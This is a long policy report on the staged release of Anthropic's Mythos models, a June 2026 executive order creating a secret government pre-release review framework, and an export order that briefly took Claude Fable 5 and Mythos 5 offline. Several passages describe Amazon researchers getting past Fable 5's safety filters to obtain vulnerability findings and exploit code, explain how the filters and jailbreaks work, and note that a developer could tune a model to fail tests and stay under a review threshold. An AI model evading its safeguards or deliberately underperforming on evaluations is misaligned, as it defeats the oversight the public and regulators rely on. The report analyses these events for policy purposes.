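The same skill serves attack and defence, so if Anthropic had released the model to everyone at once, attackers could have started using it while the flaws were still open. Staged access gives defenders time to close some of them first. Anthropic thought this urgent because it expected rivals to have similar models soon, which Graham estimated in April would take 6 to 18 months. Anthropic also believes that defenders will benefit more than attackers in the long run, since they can check code before they ship it.

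The value of a head start depends on how fast people fix flaws, and fixing them proved slower than finding them. By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 such flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had patched 75. Anthropic says that maintainers were still early in the customary 90 days for fixing a flaw before disclosure, and that it had probably missed some patches. It also concedes that it was adding to the load on already overworked maintainers, many of them volunteers. Some had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

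A patch protects only those who install it, and attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could build exploits for flaws that were public but not yet widely patched. A hospital that updates its software once a year may therefore get little from the head start, even if the software's maker is a partner.

The head start was also shorter than Graham's estimate in some respects. By May GPT-5.5 had finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, the same score as the first version of Mythos Preview that UK AISI tested. In July Kimi K3 also finished it once. Kimi K3 is weaker, but its weights are open, so no company can choose who uses it. Staged access gave defenders a useful few months, but most repairs to open-source software were unfinished when Anthropic last counted.

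### Which governments knew, and which had to ask

Anthropic says it briefed senior officials across the US government on the model's full capabilities before any external release. A spokesperson quoted in heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* called this "a priority from the start". Some partners had used the model for weeks before the announcement, so the timing of the briefings is unclear. Either they began well before April or "external release" meant the public launch. According to CNBC's anonymous sources, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI security with the heads of several technology companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, on a call about a week before the launch.

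A briefing did not guarantee access. An Anthropic official told Axios that the company had briefed the Commerce Department and CISA, the agency that helps protect banks and power plants from cyberattack, but would not say whether it had briefed the Pentagon. Two weeks after the launch, CISA still did not have the model, two sources told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). The NSA was already using it, even though its parent, the Defense Department, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". CAISI was reportedly testing it, and the Treasury was negotiating for access. Defense One (2026) reported that CISA had full access by June, but a US official said the White House had not yet given it clear rules for using the model. It isn't known whether Anthropic or the administration was responsible for the delay.

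Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of the largest American banks to warn them about the model. Bloomberg's sources said that Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley had access, and that the government had asked them to use it to search for vulnerabilities.

UK AISI was among the first bodies outside the United States to test the model. It describes its April test as "pre-deployment" but does not say when it got access. British banks were still waiting in late May, when Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said that Anthropic was willing to offer a trial but that the matter was "caught up in the process with the U.S. administration" (Reuters, *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*, 2026). By mid-July very few banks in Britain had access, and these were mainly the British operations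 of American lenders, according to the government adviser Seers interviewed in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*.

The European Union waited longest for access. Schaefer (2026) reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that by 11 May the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting the model. Meanwhile, OpenAI was sharing its own cyber model with the Commission. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, a Commission spokesman said that once its enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed.

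At the end of May Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The two sides argued for months over what ENISA could use and how, and an American export order in June complicated the talks. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reported that on 1 July the Commission confirmed the offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access". ENISA received Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, in September. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The Commission attributed the access to "constructive engagement" rather than to its new powers.

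### Who should choose?

Anthropic chose the first partners, and nothing in the public record suggests that Washington drew up the list. Anthropic soon had less freedom to add others. Schaefer reported in May that Washington opposed wider access on security grounds. A source in the Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model* thought any EU access would probably need American approval. It is therefore too simple to say, as CNBC later did, that companies chose their own partners until the government stepped in that July, at least for foreign users.

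The main objection to letting a company choose is that it decides who is protected first, and those left out cannot appeal. Paul Timmers, a former Commission official, told Schaefer that selective distribution creates "a bottleneck for access to this power". A company also has a reason to favour its customers. According to ChinaTechNews, Anthropic and OpenAI often included major business customers when they chose who got their most powerful models. This doesn't prove favouritism, since those customers may well run the most important software, but Anthropic has not published enough about its choices for outsiders to judge whether it favoured them.

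Anthropic had to select users if it wanted to keep the model from attackers, and every new user made a leak more likely. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested to Schaefer that Anthropic may have wanted the best testers with the least risk of leaks and the least bureaucracy. He called the EU's AI Office "an unknown quantity" compared with UK AISI. That is a fair reason to let UK AISI test first, but a poor one for leaving British banks waiting while the British operations of their American competitors had access.

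Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be best placed to run this work. In October, however, it announced that Glasswing members would move into an expanded version of its own verification programme, where security teams apply for one of three levels of access. Organisations no longer need an invitation, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

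## The executive order of June 2026 and its unpublished framework

Anthropic picked the first Mythos partners on its own in April 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to choose such partners together with the government, and to let officials use a model before any partner does. The president can use an executive order to direct federal agencies, such as by having the NSA build a test, but he needs a statute to make a private company take that test.

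The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* is short, and almost everything in it about model releases is in section 3.

### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3 gave a group of agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified test and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the group. They must consult several other offices, including the Commerce Department, which takes part through the head of NIST. The section does not mention CAISI, even though it was already testing unreleased models.

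Clause (a) requires the agencies to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that lets testers compare models. The agencies must also set a threshold, and a model that passes it becomes a "covered frontier model". Because only cyber capabilities count, a model that was very helpful to someone making a biological weapon but poor at attacking computers would fall outside the definition.

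Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* notes that American officials had previously relied on compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, so it knows early whether a rule will apply. But compute is a crude guide to danger, because two models trained with the same amount can differ a lot in what they can do. A capability test is a closer measure of what worries officials, but it requires a working model, so a developer may not learn that its model is covered until a few weeks before it hoped to launch. Because the test is secret, the developer can't easily work out for itself whether the model will be covered.

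The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The wording doesn't make clear whether the director only sets the threshold or also judges each model against it. Clause (b) implies that somebody will judge individual models, and the director is the obvious candidate. The other officials only advise, and section 3 gives a developer that disagrees no way to appeal.

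There is a good case for giving this job to the NSA, which knows a great deal about cyberattacks. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it has its own uses for a model that writes good exploits. Under clause (b), access must come with rules on confidentiality, security, "use" and nondisclosure. These rules could bar the NSA from using a developer's model in its own operations during a review, but outsiders can't check whether they do because the agencies have not published the framework.

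Clause (b) sets out what developers "would be able to" do under the framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". It can also work with officials to choose those partners.

The 30 days end when the developer gives the model to its partners, not when it releases the model to the public. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* accurately summarised the order as asking companies to share previews of new models before public release, but left out the partner stage. The public may get the model weeks after the partners do or, as with Mythos Preview, not at all. The word "other" also implies that the government is itself a trusted partner, and the first to receive the model. A legal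 commentary on Mondaq reads the clause correctly.

The clause sets a maximum of thirty days but no minimum, so a developer that gave officials one afternoon with a model would comply. If a developer releases a model directly to the public, there is no partner release date from which to count back. "Access" could mean an account on the developer's own service or a copy of the weights. The order also does not specify what should happen if officials find something alarming near the end of the thirty days.

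The partner clause is also vague. Developers and officials are to "collaborate" on selecting partners, but neither side has a veto, and the clause doesn't settle who decides if they disagree. According to later reports, officials were soon approving lists of partners.

Clause (c) then states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, repeats the point. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as a legal basis for blocking a release. But the clause only governs how section 3 may be read, and section 5 preserves any power that an agency has under another law. The Commerce Department could still use export law, and it did so against Anthropic later that month. Section 5 also rules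 out any right that someone could enforce against the government in court, so if officials began to act as though they had a veto, a developer would need some other law to sue under.

### How 90 days became 30

In the weeks before the order, some people around Trump wanted much more than this. Axios reported on 18 May that more than 60 of his allies, including Steve Bannon, had signed a letter urging him to test and approve the most powerful models before release. Some administration officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve new drugs before they can be sold. But according to Axios, the prevailing view inside the White House was that America would win the AI race by keeping regulation light.

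The draft order ready in late May already ruled out anything like the FDA. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls it nearly identical to the final order, including the clause denying any licensing requirement. The White House had invited the heads of the big AI companies to the Oval Office to watch Trump sign it. Then Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, led an overnight campaign against it, and the White House cancelled the ceremony. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want a "blocker" in the way of the American lead over China.

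The main change Lennett found in the June version is a shorter window for government access. The May draft would have let developers give the government access for up to 90 days before partners got a model, and the final order cut this to 30. The overnight campaign plausibly led to the cut, but the documents that might confirm this are secret, including another draft of the order dated 24 May, nine days before the signing.

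The window is voluntary and developers can shorten it as they like, so it's a little odd that it mattered so much whether the maximum was 30 days or 90. The fight over the length makes more sense if people in the industry expected the maximum to become the norm.

### The window on a calendar

Suppose a developer gives the government access to a covered model on 1 September, the day the model is ready. Suppose also that officials use the whole window, that nobody else gets the model until the window closes, and that the developer then gives its partners four weeks of access before the public release.

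| | Final order (30 days) | May draft (90 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Government gets access | 1 September | 1 September |
| Partners get the model | 1 October | 30 November |
| Public release | 29 October | 28 December |

Someone who thought the 30 days ended with public release would expect that release on 1 October, four weeks too early.

Whether a month is a long time depends on how quickly rivals catch up. Epoch AI found that between February 2024 and June 2026, leading models kept their lead for a median of 49 days. Thirty days is about 60% of that time, and 90 days is nearly double it.

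With no government window, the developer in the example could have released to partners on 1 September and to the public on 29 September. Suppose a rival would overtake it 49 days after that public release, on 17 November. With a 30-day wait, the developer would release on 29 October and lead for 19 days. With a 90-day wait, it would release 41 days after the rival had passed it. On these assumptions, the cut from 90 days to 30 gives the developer a short lead that it would not otherwise have had.

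The arithmetic is pessimistic because it assumes that government access delays the release and that the rival still releases on schedule. Developers test a model for weeks before they let any outsider in, and access need not delay the release if officials use the model during those weeks. If the rival's model is also covered and waits 30 days, both dates move and the lead stays the same. A delay shrinks a developer's lead when its closest competitor stays out of the scheme, for instance because it is Chinese.

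Mythos Preview illustrates both possibilities, although Anthropic launched it before the order existed. A 30-day review ending with the partner announcement on 7 April would have started on 8 March, when Anthropic's staff already had the model, so it would have caused no delay. But many partners had the model well before the announcement. If they got it on 17 March, for example, a full 30-day review would have had to start on 15 February, nine days before Anthropic's own staff got access. Anthropic would then have had to choose between a shorter review and later access for its partners.

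### The framework nobody outside has read

The agencies finished the framework on time. On 3 August a White House official confirmed to CBS News that it was final and that companies would come in the next day to discuss it, but gave no details. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, while the framework itself was unclassified but still not public.

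Accounts differ on how much the companies knew beforehand. Constantin wrote that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. People familiar with the plans told Semafor on the day of the meeting that AI firms, including those three and Meta, had not yet seen details. Perhaps the three had read an early draft but not the final version. The order required the agencies to design the framework "with AI developers", so if the companies had seen nothing before the meeting, the agencies did not follow part of their instructions.

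At the meeting, officials told the firms that they would not publish the framework but would hold a public event to promote it later in the month, according to Semafor. The White House did not respond when Semafor asked for its reasons. Semafor had earlier reported that people expected the framework to mirror the tests already under way. If so, the unpublished document may be fairly ordinary.

On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking him to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, organised the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology. Signatories ranged from Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right, groups that disagree about how much government should regulate AI. The letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re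 Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), accepts that officials may have good reasons to withhold some portions, but asks for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. It also points out that Congress was working on its own AI rules and would struggle to build on the framework without reading it.

CAISI also tests AI models before release, under its own agreements. Rocco's announcement of the letter, *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House*, therefore goes too far when it calls the framework "the only federal check on AI models before they are deployed".

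On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, filed a request under the Freedom of Information Act, which obliges federal agencies to hand over records unless an exemption applies. It asked for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies, the government's legal authority, and the terms of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies coordinate the repair of software flaws. It sued for the records on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argues that the value of the records "is measured in weeks", because new models were already going through the review and Congress might have to decide by 30 September whether to renew legal protections that the clearinghouse needs.

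In its first response, in September, the government handed over 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn from them only that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, were part of the discussions.

A letter of 30 October was more informative. In it, the Office of the National Cyber Director told Protect Democracy that it and three other agencies had found 30 relevant records, 60 pages in all, and would withhold every page. The office still had to list what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list. Bot Mutiny is a small site, but Protect Democracy has posted the letter itself, and the page counts add up to the stated total.

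According to the list, the framework is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government pointed to only one record on the framework's legal authority, the draft order of 24 May, which includes a discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The other 28 records are messages to AI developers about which partners could have a covered model before release. None of the framework's text was public when Bot Mutiny reported on 6 November, and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether the government may withhold it.

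The letter's reasons fit poorly with what officials had said before. The government withheld the framework partly under the national security exemption, which applies to properly classified records, but Constantin had reported in August that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it since, or the report may have been wrong. The government also relied on an exemption that protects, among other things, advice that officials give before a decision. In August a White House official had described the framework as final, so a judge may find that ground weak, though the same exemption also covers communications with the president. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request for the document, has argued that the agencies putting the framework into effect "do not have executive privilege".

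### Is the review voluntary in practice?

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes AI regulation, told Semafor much the same in August. Thierer had already complained of the "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" around the order when Trump signed it. By contrast, Senator Bernie Sanders complained the same day that the order was voluntary and "does almost nothing to protect Americans".

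There is a case for calling the review compulsory even if no official makes a threat. If a developer skipped it and released a strong model on schedule, and criminals used the model to shut down a hospital a month later, the developer would have to explain to customers, reporters and perhaps a court why it turned down a free government check. The commentary on Mondaq similarly warns that participation may be "closer to de facto mandatory" because staying out could damage a developer's reputation and bring scrutiny on national security grounds. After the export order against Anthropic, every large developer knew that such scrutiny could lead to a similar order.

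Defenders of the scheme can answer that this is ordinary prudence. Many companies follow voluntary standards because ignoring them would look bad, and nobody calls those standards licences. The order contains no penalty, lets the developer decide how much time the government gets, and doesn't require anyone to wait for a result. Developers also gave CAISI and UK AISI early access before the order existed, so their cooperation now is weak evidence of coercion.

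The best way to test whether the scheme is voluntary would be to find a developer that refused to join and see what happened to it. But the government has not disclosed which companies take part, so outsiders can't distinguish a developer that declined without consequences from one that joined. This may be the most serious problem with the secrecy, because the government asks people to believe the scheme is voluntary while withholding the facts that could show it.

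The little evidence available suggests that testing and partner selection differ in how compulsory they are in practice. A developer that gives the NSA access for a few weeks and then proceeds as planned has given up very little. If it has to wait for officials to clear each partner, the government controls who gets the model first, whatever the framework is called. The 28 messages on the government's list are about that kind of clearance. It is therefore fair to call partner selection "compulsory in practice" if developers believe they cannot go ahead without approval, but applying that description to the tests is mostly speculation.

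Protect Democracy goes further in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), writing that the executive branch is now "choosing which companies can release their products". The order's text doesn't give officials that power, and the withheld records, as the government describes them, concern early partners rather than permission for public release.

### Rules that only the large developers know

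Officials briefed a handful of firms and generally left out smaller and open-source companies, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that keeping the framework secret favors established firms.

Large developers could gain an advantage because they know roughly what the reviewers want, how they protect companies' secrets and how long they usually take, and can plan launches around them. A start-up has to ask to take part before it knows what that involves, and it may hesitate to show an unreleased model to an intelligence agency under terms it hasn't read. If it stays out, a bank choosing between two models may prefer the one that officials have already seen. Semafor reported that people in the industry already worried that firms outside the briefing might not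 opt in because they knew too little. The coalition also warns in its letter of regulatory capture, in which an industry's biggest companies end up shaping the rules meant for them.

A decent reply is that very few companies can train a model that would pass a high cyber threshold, and those companies presumably took part in the discussions. A start-up whose model falls below the threshold faces no review and may get to market faster than a large rival that waits 30 days. Under the order's text, at least, any developer can also ask the government whether its model is covered. In the White House fact sheet, the administration promises that it is not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

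That reply is weaker than it was in April, because strong cyber capabilities spread quickly. In July, Kimi K3, whose weights are public, completed a simulated network attack that no model before Mythos Preview had finished. A smaller American developer could plausibly reach the threshold soon, with no way of knowing where it is. Protect Democracy describes the framework as covering models whose code stays private, but the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported on 5 August that officials might extend it to open models. This is a problem for open-weight developers because they can't take back published weights if the rules change later.

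The worry that a confidential framework favors large developers is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it. The coalition states flatly in its letter that such a framework "disadvantages the work of smaller and open-source labs", but gives no example of a developer that has lost out. The government could also easily address the problem by briefing any developer that asked, without publishing the framework.

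### What an adversary could learn

According to the Daily Signal, the administration's defenders have justified the secrecy on the grounds that national security requires it and that the document is still changing. The October letter relies on the first reason, warning that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".

This argument is persuasive for the test itself. If the tasks became public, developers could train models on them, deliberately or by accident, and a high score would no longer show much. A foreign developer could learn from them which skills American officials consider most dangerous, and train its models in those skills. A developer that wanted to avoid review could tune a model to fail a few tasks and stay below the threshold.

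Whether to classify the threshold is a harder question. Publishing the number would help a developer aim just below it, and would give honest developers some warning. But both effects would be limited while the tasks stayed secret, because developers would find it difficult to predict their scores. Officials would therefore withhold little of value by classifying the number too.

It is very hard to see how a Chinese developer or a criminal could benefit from knowing the procedure, including how many days a review usually takes, whether testers receive the weights, what the NSA may do with a model, and how a developer can challenge a decision. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told the Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Americans for Responsible Innovation compares the framework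 to bank regulation, where outside auditors need to know how regulators define a violation. The comparison suits the procedure well but the benchmark less well, because a model could pass a test by memorising the questions, while a bank can't pass an inspection that way.

Ongoing changes to the document are a poor reason to hide it. Agencies routinely revise published rules and date each version. If anything, developers need to see a rule more when it may change between the start of a training run and the launch.

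When only part of a record is secret, the Freedom of Information Act normally requires an agency to release the rest. The government says nothing in the 60 pages can reasonably be separated. That may be true of a list of partners taken from a developer's confidential customer records, but it is much less believable for a seven-page framework that officials had planned to promote at a public event.

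## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: an export order takes released models offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department told the company to keep both models from foreigners, and that night Anthropic shut them off for every customer. Ten days before the department's action, President Trump had signed an executive order stating that it did not authorise any licensing of AI models, but the department used a different law. It let selected organisations have Mythos 5 back on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 from 1 July.

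These dates come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and a Congressional Research Service brief by Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, gives the same start and end dates for the controls. Accounts differ on the date of the first letter. Noqta dates it 1 June and has it delivered on 12 June, but the 1 June date is almost certainly a mistake. Bloomberg saw a copy dated 12 June, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Reuters also saw a copy and reported, in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent the letter on Friday 12 June.

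### Three days on the market

Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, set off the events that led to the order. Its researchers tested Fable 5, the public version with extra safeguards, found a way round some of those safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call about something else with White House officials, who referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading developer's models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

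Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, and it refused. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that it did not describe. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5. The Decoder places the 90-minute deadline after the written order, but Axios places it before, as do Herrera and Nolan.

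Lutnick's letter covered only foreigners, but he apparently meant to shut out everyone. According to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, read the letter that evening and realised it effectively meant taking the models offline. He phoned Lutnick, who replied that this was the goal.

### Why an order about foreigners shut out Americans

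An export licence is the government's permission to send a particular item to a particular foreign recipient. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which items need one, usually by publishing a rule. It can also write privately to a single company to say that it now needs a licence, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to American chip companies about particular customers in China. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic covered every foreign person in the world.

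The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, because American law counts some domestic transfers as exports. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in its own office, the law treats this as sending the technology to Canada and calls it a "deemed export". The rule does not count permanent residents as foreign persons, so the company could show the same technology to a Canadian with a green card without a licence.

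Anthropic therefore needed a licence before any foreign person could use either model, and the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties if it failed to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Checks at login would have missed some foreign users, because many businesses build Claude into their own software, and a foreign contractor can use the model through that software without an Anthropic account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for such hidden connections, including systems that switch automatically to the newest model.

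The department's power over exports does not extend to an American using an American product in the United States. Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from other users. A developer that had already verified every user's nationality could presumably have obeyed the same letter and kept serving Americans.

The letter also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a control could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Lutnick exempted these employees on 26 June, but only for Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. They remained barred from Fable 5 for another four days.

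### Is using a model an export?

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, a law firm's analysis on Mondaq, describes the two legal powers that Lutnick cited. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

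The second power poorly fits what Lutnick did. Concern about Russian and Chinese military intelligence could justify keeping the models from Russia and China, which Anthropic was already doing, but it is a weak reason to cut off a British bank. Reuters reported that the letter cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, while Bloomberg reported that it gave no basis for the restrictions. Both reports can be accurate if the letter cited the risk without giving evidence for it.

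A more basic question is whether the user of a hosted model receives an export at all. The user sends a request over the internet and gets an answer, but the weights stay where they are. A deemed export occurs only if the company "releases" technology or source code to a foreign person, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the bureau said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. Mondaq cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside its rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under those rules, which suggests that its members thought the bureau lacked the power to regulate it.

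One reply is that access can leak a model's abilities even if its weights never move. In "distillation", a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of this. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reconstructing ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the law does not treat giving a foreigner that version as a deemed export. By the same reasoning, it is hard to see why letting a foreigner chat with a model should count as releasing the model just because distillation is possible.

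Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. The rules define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled technology. This would justify blocking certain answers. To justify blocking all foreign access, the department would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers, a point the two sides disputed. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless adds in the government's favour that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software.

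Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Bullock's view is more convincing as applied to ordinary customers, because the bureau's past opinions support it. The government's case is much stronger for Anthropic employees who handle the weights directly.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order vacated, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the company claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the government had exceeded its statutory powers. The department lifted the controls a week later, which gave Legion most of what it wanted without a ruling on whether using a model is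 an export.

### What Amazon found

Amazon's researchers phrased their requests so that Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit one. The government considered this a serious failure. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and said Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety by refusing to fix the flaw or pull the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

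Anthropic called the finding narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, complained that the government had given the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and described the flaws listed there as minor, already known, and discoverable by other public models. According to the later post, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model that Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit.

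Anthropic ran these tests itself and had good reason to want this result. In its first statement, it mentioned only that the model had identified flaws and left out the demonstration of an exploit, the kind of ability that had worried Anthropic most about Mythos Preview. But outsiders with the report could repeat the comparison, and people with relevant expertise agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that normal defenders would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

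Anthropic's explanation of its filters helps clarify the dispute. The filters are smaller AI systems that read a conversation and block dangerous requests. They make mistakes, so Anthropic sets them to block many harmless requests as well. As a result, someone can get slightly past the filters without obtaining dangerous help, and Anthropic believes that Amazon's method did only this. A universal jailbreak, which works for many forbidden requests, would produce dangerous help, but Anthropic says nobody had found one for Fable 5.

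Anthropic seems to be right about the particular finding, because attackers could get the same help from several cheaper models, so taking Fable 5 offline did little to stop them. The government's stronger argument was that Fable 5's filters might also let through something more dangerous. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so a gap in its filters could expose far more than the same gap in a weaker model, and on 11 June officials could not know whether this gap was the only one. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. This would be a reasonable ground for treating Fable 5 differently, but it isn't evidence that anyone had gained access to its more dangerous abilities.

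Officials may also have had other motives. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects the order to worries that someone in China had gained access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos access, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of those added was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. Anthropic was also still in a separate court dispute with the Pentagon, which led some people to suspect that the order was a punishment. None of this proves that the jailbreak was a pretext, but it helps explain why officials had so little patience with Anthropic by 12 June.

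### Why weeks of testing did not prevent the dispute

Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch. It says that the US government, UK AISI, private groups and its own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking those safeguards, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak. At launch, it warned that people would probably find smaller jailbreaks, and Amazon found one of this kind within two days.

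The tests gave officials information about the safeguards, but nobody had agreed beforehand what result would be bad enough to stop a release or undo one. Anthropic now writes that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. The framework in the June executive order might have provided such a standard for cyber capabilities, but it was still two months from completion.

It is also unclear what the government told Anthropic before the launch. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified officials several times and that they had not objected. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release. But Axios first reported that the administration had tried and failed to stop the release, according to 9to5Mac. The Washington Post reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came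 out.

The claims of consent come from Anthropic's side, so they deserve some caution. All four accounts could be roughly true if different officials held different views. The people who tested the filters may have been satisfied while people at the NSA were alarmed, and Anthropic may have taken the lack of a formal objection as permission. When nobody in government is responsible for the final decision, a developer can complete every test it is offered and still not know whether it may launch.

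### The terms of the return

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and its co-founder Tom Brown went through the model's behaviour line by line with government specialists. The US official who spoke to Axios said that Anthropic wanted to prove it had already solved the problem, but that CAISI and the NSA judged its first changes inadequate and it had to make more.

Lutnick first eased the order after two weeks, in a letter of 26 June that let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he kept the controls on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Four days later he wrote to Brown that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls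 on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Anthropic's main technical change was a new filter aimed at Amazon's method. The company says the filter blocks the method in more than 99% of cases, tells the user, and passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. The filter also blocks some harmless coding work that was allowed before. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained within days that the model had become worse, especially for coding and basic biology.

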